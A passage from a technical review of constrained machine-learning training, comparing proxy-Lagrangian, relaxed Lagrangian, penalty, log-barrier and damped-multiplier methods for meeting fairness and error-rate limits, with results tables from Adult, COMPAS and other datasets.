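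Variable binning was less reliable in a second task, where the models predicted a number whose distribution had to be similar across groups. The training constraint allowed a difference of up to 0.01 in each of ten output ranges. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, variable binning changed one of these differences by 0.18 on the test set, compared with at most 0.01 for hashing. The 2019 paper left open how to preserve overall rates while also treating similar people alike, and *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) addresses that question.

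No method of converting a stochastic classifier into a deterministic one can succeed on every dataset. If 30% of the negatives are identical and the limit on the false positive rate is 25%, a deterministic classifier can't flag any of these examples, because it would have to flag them all and break the limit, but a stochastic classifier can flag up to five in six. Cotter and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error that conversion introduces. The bound is large when the stochastic classifier's decisions about a common type of example are very random. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that stochastic classifiers can systematically outperform deterministic ones when many examples have the same probability of being positive.

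A simpler approach drops the mixture and keeps only the multipliers. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) fixes them at their learned values and trains once more, which may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the limits. In the cosine example, however, fixing λ at 1 gives either x = 0, with a loss of 1, or x = π/2, which exceeds the limit by 0.4. The approach is safe only when a single model is close to the equilibrium.

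A single model can also make random decisions. Goh and colleagues point out that if a classifier flags each example with a probability equal to the ramp's value, the ramp gives its exact expected false positive rate. On the ten scores, such a classifier would flag the example at −0.2 with probability 0.3 and the one at 0.4 with probability 0.9, for an expected rate of 22%. However, Goh and colleagues found that deterministic decisions seemed to work better in practice.

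### When a single model is enough

Variable binning suggests that a sufficiently flexible model might not need randomness. If one classifier could make A's decisions on a representative quarter of the examples and C's on the rest, it would have the same rates as the mixture. The theory of constrained learning develops this idea through the duality gap, which is the lowest loss of any single feasible model minus the highest value that the multiplier player can guarantee by choosing λ first. In the cosine example, the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

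*The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) bounded this gap for models with finitely many parameters and limited data. The same group's *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) shows that the gap can be zero even for non-convex losses. This holds when no single example has a positive probability, as with continuous features, and the class of models is rich enough to combine any two models in the way just described.

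Real models are less flexible, so some gap remains. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, state a bound for convex losses:

duality gap ≤ M ν (1 + Λ)

Here M is the steepest slope of the losses, ν measures how closely the model can approximate any function in a much richer class, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly modified version of the problem. Larger neural networks have a smaller ν and so a smaller gap. But a counted rate is an average of indicators, which jump between 0 and 1, so its M is infinite. The bound therefore covers limits on smooth quantities, such as average cross-entropy, but not limits on counts.

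A small gap also does not guarantee that the final model is feasible. Elenter and colleagues prove that any model minimising the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers has constraint values close to those of the ideal solution, again if the model is rich enough. The result assumes convexity in the model's outputs rather than its parameters, so it covers neural networks. But it requires the optimal multipliers and an exact minimiser. In a fairness example from the same paper, the model violated at least one constraint on 85% of the iterations shown after accuracy had settled, so stopping at an arbitrary point would probably have given an infeasible model.

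*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) notes that the earlier guarantees do not cover equality constraints, and that replacing an equality with two very tight inequalities can make the problem numerically unstable.

Another approach, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a squared penalty for violations to the Lagrangian, which can turn the best single solution into a minimum that training can converge to. Ramirez and colleagues' damped updates are equivalent to this method, which explains why they reached 0.644 in the cosine example. *AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves that the method closes the duality gap and that its successive models approach a feasible optimum, so no mixture is needed.

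They tested this on COMPAS with a smooth constraint that penalised changes in the predicted probabilities when a person's recorded gender or race changed. Changing the recorded gender flipped 7.6% of predictions for the last model from ordinary Lagrangian training and 1.5% for the last model from the augmented version. A mixture of the ordinary models did about as well as the augmented model. But the proofs require twice-differentiable constraints and nearly perfect minimisation at each step, so they don't cover counted rates or neural networks trained in the usual way.

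*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) explains more precisely when a single model is enough, by studying the lowest value of the Lagrangian as a function of λ. In the cosine example, this is the smaller of 0.4λ and 1 − 0.6λ, which rises with a slope of 0.4 until λ = 1 and then falls with a slope of −0.6. These slopes are the constraint values at the two ends of the range. The optimal λ is at the kink, where only a mixture of the two ends makes the constraint average zero.

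If the function has no kink at the optimal λ, it has only one slope there, and a single model can have the corresponding constraint values. Rahimi and colleagues prove that, under further technical conditions, enough data then leads to a single model that is feasible and nearly optimal. Otherwise, the model may still violate a constraint however much data there is. The results apply to similarity-based kernel methods and do not require convex losses. Rahimi and colleagues are motivated partly by constraints on error rates and recall, but they assume that the learner can minimise the Lagrangian directly, which gradient descent cannot do when the rates are computed by counting.

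## What the experiments found

Cotter and colleagues first tested the proxy-Lagrangian on Adult, the census dataset on which a classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary training on this data gives the groups unequal recall. A linear classifier without constraints found high-earning Black people only 81.6% as often as high earners in general, and high-earning women 89.5% as often. Cotter and colleagues required at least 95% for each of four groups: women, men, Black people and white people. If P is the set of all high earners and Pₖ is the set of high earners in group k, the constraint for that group is

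0.95 p⁺(P) − p⁺(Pₖ) ≤ 0

The training data covered about 26,000 people, and the test data covered another 16,281. Training took 5,000 steps with batches of 100, and saving the model every 50 steps produced 100 models for the mixture. Both the relaxed Lagrangian and the proxy-Lagrangian used hinges as surrogates. The table shows results on the test data, with each group's recall as a percentage of the overall recall.

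| Method | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Relaxed Lagrangian, 100 models | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Relaxed Lagrangian, shrunk to 3 models | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, 100 models | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, shrunk to 3 models | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

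The shrunken proxy mixture removed most of the inequality without raising the error rate. It met all four limits on the training data, where the figures for women and Black people were both 95.0%, but narrowly missed two on the test data. The relaxed Lagrangian met every limit by more than necessary, and its shrunken mixture made about 200 more mistakes on the test set than the unconstrained classifier.

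The overshoot is larger than the looseness of a hinge would normally explain. If the hinges form an upper bound on the constraint, as the definition of a proxy requires, the hinge version for group k can only hold if

mean score in Pₖ ≥ 0.95 × (1 + mean score in P)

Men and women together make up all of P, so at least one of the two groups has a mean score no higher than the overall mean. Both constraints can therefore hold only if the overall mean is at least 19. Training with the hinge loss does little to push the mean that high, because raising a positive example's score above 1 doesn't reduce the loss further. The relaxed multipliers probably kept rising throughout training. The proxy-Lagrangian used the same hinges, but its weights were adjusted according to the true rates, which were easy to bring within the limits.

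The same paper includes an experiment with a neural network of 1,024 hidden units, trained on the corrupted handwritten digits mentioned earlier. Constrained training gave error rates of 1.62% to 1.67% on the four versions of the data, compared with 1.75% to 1.92% for ordinary training. But the constraints were smooth losses, so the experiment did not test proxies.

### Seven datasets and twelve procedures

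Cotter and colleagues released a much larger study as a preprint in 2018 and published it in 2019. The preprint covers seven datasets, and the last four in this table come from Google.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Model | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Whether a customer will sign up for a product | Linear | Positive rate in each of five age bands at most 2 points above the overall rate |
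| Adult | Whether a person has a high income | Linear | Recall in four groups at least 95% of overall recall |
| COMPAS | Whether a person will reoffend | Network, 10 hidden units | Recall in four groups at most 5 points above overall recall |
| Business Entity Resolution | Whether two descriptions refer to the same business | Network, 16 hidden units | Recall of at least 95% in 16 countries, for chains and for other businesses; one limit on a difference in accuracy |
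| Thresholding | Whether a search result is worth showing | Network, 32 hidden units | Accuracy of at least 67% on 1,814 examples labelled by experts |
| Map Intent | Whether a search calls for a map | Lattice, 93,600 parameters | Accuracy in ten regions at least as high as the existing classifier's |
| Filtering | Whether to discard a search result | Lattice, 3,305 parameters | At most 5% of the existing classifier's correct decisions lost in each of ten regions |

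A lattice model combines many small look-up tables and interpolates between their entries. Its designers can force the score to rise or fall steadily with a feature. Map Intent had 148,800 such constraints, which the software enforced separately after each batch. They did not visibly interfere with the rate constraints.

Cotter and colleagues compared three training methods: the relaxed Lagrangian with hinges, the proxy-Lagrangian, and the simple proxy variant. From each method they took four results: a full mixture that uses all the saved models equally often, the small mixture found by the linear program, the best single model, and the last model. They compared these twelve procedures with unconstrained training.

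### Choosing a model by two criteria

Each constrained method has two learning rates to tune, one for the parameters and one for the multipliers. Cotter and colleagues committed to one setting before seeing any test data, as a practitioner has to. Researchers often avoid this choice by plotting the trade-off between accuracy and constraint violation on the test set for every setting.

The researchers applied the ranking rule described earlier to settings, using validation data and breaking ties in favor of the lower loss. For the first Adult experiment, they had ranked each constraint separately. The rule guarantees that no other candidate has both a lower loss and a smaller violation than the chosen one, because such a candidate would have ranked higher on both lists.

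However, the rule does not prioritize models that meet the limits. Suppose four candidates have losses of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.40, and violations of 5, 2, 1 and 0 points. The worse of each candidate's two ranks, for loss and for violation, is 4, 3, 3 and 4 respectively. The tie-break selects the candidate with a loss of 0.31, which breaks the limit by two points even though the fourth candidate meets it. Cotter and colleagues tried several rules and found none perfect. In their results, the "best" model may therefore violate a constraint even on the training data.

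### Results on three of the datasets

Each entry below gives the error rate in percent, followed by the largest violation of any limit in percentage points. A negative violation means the model met every limit by some margin.

| Procedure | COMPAS, training | COMPAS, test | Business, training | Business, test | Map Intent, training | Map Intent, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 30.6 / 11.5 | 31.1 / 10.8 | 12.2 / 17.3 | 15.2 / 23.6 | 30.9 / 1.9 | 31.0 / 3.2 |
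| Relaxed, full mixture | 28.8 / 10.9 | 32.0 / 9.2 | 33.1 / −2.6 | 34.5 / −0.8 | 31.0 / 1.9 | 31.1 / 2.1 |
| Relaxed, small mixture | 37.1 / 0.0 | 36.8 / 2.8 | 24.1 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 2.8 | 31.3 / 1.8 | 31.2 / 3.1 |
| Relaxed, best | 28.4 / 8.0 | 32.2 / 8.0 | 26.6 / −0.8 | 27.9 / 0.3 | 30.6 / 1.7 | 31.0 / 2.5 |
| Relaxed, last | 28.8 / 12.8 | 32.3 / 10.0 | 24.8 / −1.8 | 26.2 / 4.2 | 30.6 / 1.8 | 31.0 / 2.2 |
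| Proxy-Lagrangian, full mixture | 29.7 / 2.6 | 32.2 / 5.5 | 15.1 / 9.5 | 17.6 / 19.3 | 30.0 / 0.2 | 30.2 / 2.0 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, small mixture | 31.3 / 0.0 | 31.7 / 1.1 | 17.5 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 9.0 | 29.5 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 1.8 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, best | 30.1 / 2.8 | 31.3 / 3.6 | 14.1 / 6.8 | 17.0 / 17.1 | 29.5 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 1.8 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, last | 30.2 / 4.1 | 31.6 / 4.8 | 17.0 / 2.5 | 19.3 / 8.5 | 29.5 / 0.1 | 30.0 / 1.9 |
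| Simple variant, full mixture | 29.9 / 3.2 | 30.9 / 3.2 | 19.3 / 0.1 | 20.9 / 7.7 | 31.0 / 1.3 | 31.1 / 2.4 |
| Simple variant, small mixture | 31.5 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 1.5 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 20.6 / 7.5 | 30.7 / 0.9 | 31.0 / 2.3 |
| Simple variant, best | 31.1 / −0.7 | 31.0 / −0.9 | 18.9 / 0.3 | 20.5 / 7.5 | 30.7 / 0.9 | 31.0 / 2.3 |
| Simple variant, last | 29.4 / 3.3 | 31.3 / 3.3 | 19.7 / 0.1 | 21.3 / 7.5 | 30.7 / 1.0 | 31.0 / 2.4 |

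On COMPAS, the relaxed Lagrangian hardly enforced the limits, and its last model violated them more on the training data than the unconstrained model did. The hinge versions of these limits probably had no solution, because they require the mean score of reoffenders in each group to be at least 0.95 below the mean for all reoffenders, which cannot be true of both men and women. The simple variant's best model was the only one of the twelve results to meet every limit on the test data, and its error rate was about the same as the unconstrained model's.

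Bank Marketing has the same problem, because its five age bands together make up the whole dataset. The last relaxed model gave everybody the same answer, which satisfies any limit on differences between groups but makes the classifier useless.

Most of the limits in Business Entity Resolution each apply to a single recall rate, so a model can satisfy their hinge versions by predicting positive very often. The relaxed Lagrangian did this, and its last model had a test error of 26.2%, compared with 19.3% for the proxy-Lagrangian's last model. But it came closer to meeting the limits on the test set, with a violation of 4.2 points instead of 8.5. All the proxy-Lagrangian classifiers violated a limit by at least 7.5 points on the test set, partly because some countries had few examples.

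It is hard to say which method did better on this dataset. The hinge's looseness created an accidental safety margin, which a user of proxies could create deliberately by training with a recall limit above 95%. It would be more useful to compare error rates at equal test violations, but Cotter and colleagues trained all the methods with the same nominal limits, so their results don't allow this.

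The full proxy-Lagrangian succeeded most clearly on Map Intent, where its small mixture and best model had a lower error rate than any result from the other two methods, and a smaller violation. With 120,000 test examples, a difference of one percentage point is far too large to be due to which examples were chosen.

The cause is less clear, because the constrained model also had a lower *training* error than the unconstrained one, 29.5% compared with 30.9%. A constraint only narrows the choice of models, so it can't improve the lowest achievable loss. Unconstrained training may have stopped short of its best solution, or the loss may have been a poor guide to the error rate. Tuning may also have contributed, because unconstrained training had only one learning rate to vary, while the constrained methods had more combinations to choose from.

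### Did the true counts help?

In the preprint, Cotter and colleagues advise practitioners not to relax the constraint for both players, since this "generally (but not always)" gave worse test results. But they also say it is "inconclusive" whether the proxy-Lagrangian gives better solutions in practice. Their evidence is stronger on the training data than on the test data, where a lower error rate often came with a larger constraint violation.

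The next table compares the best single models from the relaxed Lagrangian and the simple proxy variant on all seven datasets. Each entry gives the test error and the largest violation. For Thresholding, the violation is on the expert-labelled examples used in training.

| Dataset | Relaxed Lagrangian, best | Simple proxy variant, best |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 9.6 / −0.5 | 9.5 / −0.6 |
| Adult | 14.5 / −3.2 | 14.3 / −0.2 |
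| COMPAS | 32.2 / 8.0 | 31.0 / −0.9 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 27.9 / 0.3 | 20.5 / 7.5 |
| Thresholding | 35.6 / −0.3 | 35.2 / −0.1 |
| Map Intent | 31.0 / 2.5 | 31.0 / 2.3 |
| Filtering | 34.1 / −0.7 | 31.9 / 1.4 |

The proxy variant was at least as accurate as the relaxed one on every dataset, though several of the differences are tiny. On five of the seven datasets, it also either met the limits or came closer to them. On the other two, Business Entity Resolution and Filtering, the relaxed variant was less accurate but violated the limits less.

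Filtering also shows why someone might accept a less accurate classifier. Unconstrained training reduced the error rate from the existing classifier's 39.7% to 27.6%. But in at least one region, the new classifier misclassified 37% of the cases that the existing one had got right. The simple variant's best model limited this figure to 6.4% in the worst region, and its error rate was still almost eight percentage points lower than the existing classifier's.

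The comparison probably understates the value of counting, because the relaxed method seems to have used true counts as well. Its small mixtures have a training violation of exactly zero on six of the seven datasets, which would be unlikely unless the linear program used the original constraints. In the first Adult experiment, however, Cotter and colleagues used hinge bounds throughout for the relaxed method. This may explain why the two studies' results on Adult differ. The small mixtures' test errors were 15.5% and 14.2% in the first study, but 14.4% and 14.3% in the second.

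The last models involve no selection among saved models, and with them the gap on Adult reappears, with 15.5% for the relaxed Lagrangian and 14.4% for the proxy-Lagrangian. Much of the benefit on Adult therefore seems to come from using the true counts, either to set the multipliers or to choose among the saved models. Selection alone was not enough on COMPAS, where the relaxed method's small mixture had a test error of 36.8%. None of its saved models seems to have had both a low error rate and a small violation.

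The preprint slightly overstates one result. It says the simple variant's small mixture had lower training error and lower training violation than the relaxed small mixture in all seven experiments. The tables show lower error in only six. The exception was Thresholding, where the simple variant's error was 36.05% and the relaxed method's was 36.01%. The violation was lower on two datasets and zero for both methods on the other five. The difference on Thresholding is negligible, so the correction hardly weakens the case for proxies.

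### Swap regret, mixtures and single models

The theory requires the multiplier player to have low swap regret, but Cotter and colleagues found no clear practical need for it. The simple variant usually had slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher test errors than the full proxy-Lagrangian. The full method did notably better on both measures only on the Map Intent dataset.

On Adult, the full method's small mixture failed, with a largest test violation of 5.6 points, as bad as training without constraints. Cotter and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, since the training set contained only 345 high-earning Black people and the test set 179. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small mixture already had a violation of 1.8 points on the training data, while the full mixture it came from had only 0.5. The linear program is supposed to prevent such an increase,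 and Cotter and colleagues write in the preprint that the small mixtures never have a larger training violation. Perhaps the program used different measurements, or the table contains a mistake.

A single model was often good enough. On the test data, the best model from the proxy-Lagrangian was never worse than the small mixture on both error and violation at once. It could still be a poor choice. On Business Entity Resolution, its violation was 17.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the mixture. The ranking rule had selected a model with a training violation of 6.8 points, even though the last model's was only 2.5.

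Taking the last model is even riskier, because error and constraint violation can oscillate during training, as they did on COMPAS. Cotter and colleagues reported that the last model did worse than the best model on four of the seven datasets and about as well on the other three. They recommend either the proxy-Lagrangian's small mixture or the simple variant's best model. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* also found that training with single gradient steps could produce feasible, accurate models without randomisation, but warns that the last model is not necessarily the best.

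These comparisons between procedures are not very precise. The preprint gives one result per procedure and doesn't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated. The COMPAS test set has only 1,225 people, so each error rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from sampling alone. Most of the differences in test error on that dataset are no larger than this. The neural networks were also very small by current standards, with at most 32 hidden units.

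### Later comparisons

Most recent benchmarks test something other than limits on counted rates, so they fill few of these gaps. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) includes a fairness problem on COMPAS, with a limit on the ratio between two groups' positive rates. The paper replaces the constraints with convex surrogates and measures how much computation each solver needs to come within one millionth of the best solution. A solver can reach that accuracy while the counted rates remain far from the required ratio.

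In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained a small network ten times with each method to predict income from US census data for Oklahoma. Four of the methods limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. Kliachkin and colleagues chose this limit because the loss is continuous, and they did not test proxy constraints. They did measure the resulting rates, so the benchmark is a useful test of what a smooth constraint achieves.

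The table shows averages on the test data. The gap, calculated from the published fairness measure, is the difference between the groups' positive classification rates. When there are two groups, the gap is twice that measure.

| Method | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.9% | 19.6 points |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 20.6 points |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 17.2 points |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 16.6 points |
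| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 11.6 points |

The switching subgradient method takes a step to reduce the loss when the constraint is nearly met, and a step to reduce the violation otherwise. According to Kliachkin and colleagues, it satisfied the limit on the loss difference best, but the gap in positive rates was slightly larger than without any constraint. They also write that the method favoured the objective over the constraints, which is hard to reconcile with how well it satisfied the limit. Equal average losses don't imply equal positive rates, so the larger gap is not a failure of the optimiser. Somebody who cared about the rates would have needed to constrain them directly.

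*Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (Peng, Travadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a smooth approximation can mislead even when the constraint is on the right quantity, in this case precision. In the paper's toy dataset, each example has a single feature, and the classifier only chooses a threshold for it. When a moderately steep sigmoid replaces the indicator, the approximate precision stays below 80% at every useful threshold, so a precision of 90% looks unreachable. Yet the true precision is 100% at every threshold between 0.5 and 2, since no negative example lies above 0.5. Training with a proxy constraint would avoid this particular error, because it measures precision by counting. The paper's own method replaces each indicator with an equivalent continuous condition, and it did better than the existing methods tested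 on image, text and tabular data.

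## Penalties, Lagrangian methods and threshold adjustment compared

Most of the experiments so far compare proxy constraints with the relaxed Lagrangian. Someone who has to meet an error limit would probably first consider simpler options, such as adding a penalty to the loss, or training normally and then adjusting the threshold. The methods differ in what the user has to set, whether they target the true rate, how much computation they need and what they guarantee.

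### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty adds w × g(θ) to the loss, where w is a fixed weight and g must be a surrogate. Ramirez and colleagues raise three objections to using fixed penalties when the limit is a firm requirement.

In some problems, no weight leads to the best permitted model. The four saved models from an earlier example have false positive rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and losses of 0.40, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.25. Under a limit of 25%, the best single model is the one with a rate of 20%. But if we add w times the false positive rate to the loss, the 40% model has the lowest total for w below 0.3, the 30% model for w between 0.3 and 0.6, and the 10% model for w above 0.6, so no weight leads to the 20% model. The cosine example has the same problem, since every weight leads to one end of the range. In a convex problem, the optimal multiplier is a suitable weight, but the user rarely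 knows its value.

Finding a weight by trial and error also takes a lot of computation, because each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, aiming to switch off about half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They needed five more runs to find a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5% active. A weight that works for one network may fail for another, and with several constraints the user has to tune all the weights together.

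The remaining objection to penalties is about accountability. Anyone can check whether a classifier meets a limit of "at most 1% false positives", and changing 1% to 2% visibly relaxes that limit. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like ordinary tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared how hard the two approaches are to tune. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. No weight gave an average close to 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight tried, 2.15, gave 75%. Lagrangian training reached 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes. One of the five that failed was zero, which never applies the constraint.

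In the successful runs, the multiplier settled at 1.83, between the two fixed weights whose results fell on either side of the target. A fixed weight near 1.83 might have worked, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep could find one. The test is therefore good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, but it doesn't show that a penalty cannot reach the target.

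The constrained quantity in this test is a smooth surrogate, because it averages probabilities instead of counting decisions. The Lagrangian models had a training accuracy of 84.25%, or 63 mistakes in 400. Even if all 63 were class 1 points labelled as class 0, only 263 points, or 66%, would be labelled 0. These models therefore meet the 70% limit on average probability but would fail a 70% limit on decisions. The data come from an example by Cotter and colleagues, who constrained the decisions themselves and used proxies. Ramirez and colleagues chose the smooth quantity so that the penalty and the Lagrangian would solve the same problem.

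Ramirez and colleagues also discuss several arguments for penalties. A penalty is often the better description of a preference that has no firm threshold. Penalties fit into existing training code, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result, though Ramirez and colleagues reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add more settings. A limit met on the training data may fail on new data, but this is equally true with a penalty. In their measurements, constraints added little computing time per run, at 5.2% for the probability constraint and 1.6% for the limit on connections.

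A fixed penalty can still produce the right count if the user measures the true rate after each run and adjusts the weight. SearchFair, described earlier, automates this when the constraint is on a gap between two groups, but it trains a new model at every step of the search. A multiplier updated using the count makes similar adjustments within a single run.

Adjustable weights may help even when nobody needs an exact limit. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a model to detect unsupported claims in AI-generated text, using constraints that encouraged it to give the same answer when a claim was paraphrased. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 79.7 over 11 tasks with adjustable multipliers and 77.3 with fixed ones. However, the researchers set every constraint's tolerance to zero, and the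 constrained quantities (a divergence and a loss) are never negative. The multipliers could therefore only stay level or grow, so the experiment compared a constant penalty with a growing one.

### Penalising only the violation

Ramirez and colleagues exempt one family of penalties from their criticism: those that apply only when the model breaks the limit. The most common is the quadratic penalty,

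(w/2) × max(0, g(θ))²

which is zero while the model meets the limit. Its slope is w × max(0, g) × (slope of g), so w × max(0, g) acts like a multiplier that is proportional to the current violation.

The pressure therefore disappears exactly at the limit. Suppose a multiplier of 2 is needed to balance the gradient of the ordinary loss. With w = 100, training settles where 100g = 2, which is two percentage points over the limit. With w = 1,000, the excess shrinks to 0.2 points, but a very large weight makes the function steep on one side of the limit and difficult to minimise. The classical solution is to train in stages, increasing the weight each time and starting from the previous stage's result. Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, prove that under certain conditions this procedure approaches points that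 satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The proof assumes smooth constraints.

As explained earlier, errors in mini-batch estimates don't cancel out when negative values are replaced with zero, and this can bias the penalty even for a model that is well inside its limit. Suppose the true false positive rate is 20%, five points below a limit of 25%, and each batch contains 32 negative examples. By chance, 17% of batches will have a rate above 25%. The average of max(0, g) over many batches is about one percentage point, although the true violation is zero, so the penalty continues to affect the training of a model that already meets its limit.

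Lanzillotta and colleagues avoid this bias because each of their constraints concerns a single example. In their application, a network hides a watermark in medical images, and the limit applies to each image separately. Each constraint can be computed exactly from its own image, and the total penalty is an average over images, which a mini-batch can estimate without bias. A false positive rate is a property of the whole dataset, so a single example is not enough to determine whether it is too high.

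For such a rate, a penalty could use the actual count to measure the size of the violation and a proxy to supply the slope. Its gradient would still fall to zero at the limit, and the bias from small batches would remain.

### Log barriers

A log barrier applies pressure before the model reaches the limit. It adds

−(1/t) log(−g(θ))

to the loss, where t is a positive number that the user sets. The expression only exists when g is negative, and it rises to infinity as g approaches zero. The implied multiplier is 1/(t × (−g)). With t = 5 and a limit of 25%, this gives 0.8 at a false positive rate of zero and 4 at a rate of 20%.

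An ordinary barrier requires a model that already meets every limit, and finding one can be as hard as the original problem. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, remove this requirement by replacing the curve with a straight line once g exceeds −1/t²:

t × g − (1/t) log(1/t²) + 1/t

The line meets the curve smoothly and continues past the limit, so training can start from any model. With t = 5, the line begins at g = −0.04, and from there on the implied multiplier is 5, however large the violation. Training then increases t in stages.

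A barrier can leave the model slightly under the limit, whereas a quadratic penalty leaves it slightly over. If the loss again requires a multiplier of 2, the model settles ten points inside the limit at t = 5 and one point inside at t = 50. For a convex problem with one constraint, Kervadec and colleagues prove that a feasible solution found this way has a loss at most 1/t above the best possible. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, and a barrier on an error rate would again need a surrogate.

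### Reports that penalties beat Lagrangian training

Some researchers chose penalties because of disappointing experiments with Lagrangian methods in computer vision. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) estimated the positions of 17 joints in photographs of people walking, with equality constraints on how the joints relate to one another. Simple squared penalties gave better results than exact constraints and took far less computing. But their constrained method was very different from the updates in this report, because at every step it replaced the constraints with linear approximations and solved a huge system of linear equations. Márquez-Neila and colleagues blame the poor results on the difficulty of keeping these approximations independent of one another.

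In *Constrained-CNN Losses for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to outline organs in medical scans when only a tiny fraction of the pixels had labels (0.1% for the heart). They used a quadratic penalty to keep the size of the outlined region within set bounds. Their outlines were substantially better than those from an earlier Lagrangian method by Pathak and colleagues. That method applies the constraints to a set of artificial labels and trains the network to match them, rather than constraining the network's own output.

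*Discretely-constrained deep network for weakly supervised segmentation* (2019) cites this result as evidence that the penalty is more accurate and stable when few pixels have labels. In *Constrained Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation* (2021), Bateson, Dolz and colleagues also chose a quadratic penalty, partly because they were concerned that Lagrangian training would be unstable. They conceded that a penalty does not guarantee that the limits will be met.

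The 2019 paper on log barriers includes a more direct test, which uses ordinary multiplier updates and measures the overlap between predicted and correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. On prostate scans with a limit on region size, the ordinary Lagrangian scored 0.75, a version that ignores satisfied constraints scored 0.79, and the extended barrier scored 0.82. With many competing constraints, the barrier scored 0.81, while the quadratic penalty and both Lagrangian methods scored zero. In the version that ignores satisfied constraints, multipliers can never fall, and the average multiplier on one constraint had reached 350 million after 200 passes through the data.

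Multipliers are poorly suited to constraints on individual images. In the ordinary Lagrangian method, every image had its own multipliers, and updating them took an extra pass through the training set. This slowed training by about 25%, compared with at most 5% for penalties and barriers. A limit on a false positive rate needs only one multiplier for the whole dataset, and each batch can update it, which is why Ramirez and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead.

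The medical studies also had a different purpose. They used size limits to help a network learn from few labels, so the main measure of success was the quality of the outlines. A method can do well on that measure while breaking some of the limits. The constrained sizes were also sums of predicted probabilities, which are differentiable, so none of these experiments tested a constraint on counted errors.

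### Damping the multipliers

Ordinary multiplier updates are prone to oscillation. A multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the model is back at the limit. It is highest at that point, so it pushes the model well inside the limit. The multiplier then falls slowly, and the model drifts back into violation.

Damped updates, which settled the cosine example, counter this by responding to the change in the violation too. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, study the update

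λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ gₜ + ω (gₜ − gₜ₋₁))

where gₜ is the current value of the constraint, gₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and ω sets the amount of damping. Suppose λ is 0.5, η_λ is 2, ω is 4 and the limit is 25%. If the false positive rate has just fallen from 35% to 30%, the ordinary update raises λ to 0.6, because the model is still over the limit. The damped update lowers it to 0.4, because the violation is already shrinking. If the rate had instead risen from 25% to 30%, the damped update would have raised λ to 0.8.

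Engineers call this a proportional-integral (PI) controller. When we add up the updates, the differences between successive violations cancel, leaving only the last violation minus the first. So as long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value, plus η_λ times the sum of all past violations (the integral part), plus ω times the net change in the violation since the start (the proportional part).

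The augmented Lagrangian produces almost the same weights by another route. Its squared penalty gives the slope of g a weight of

max(0, λ + c g)

where c controls the strength of the penalty. This weight also combines accumulated violations with the current one. The multiplier λ can maintain pressure at the limit, so the model doesn't have to stay in violation as it does with a quadratic penalty alone. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for equality constraints the two methods take the model through exactly the same steps, and that for inequality constraints they converge to the same solutions. The equivalence holds when training takes one gradient step on the parameters for each multiplier update. If each round involves several steps, they recommend the augmented Lagrangian itself. More damping reduces the oscillation, but too much makes the problem difficult to optimise.

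In the COMPAS experiment by Boero and colleagues, the multipliers kept cycling under ordinary Lagrangian training but followed a much smoother path under the augmented Lagrangian with the same settings.

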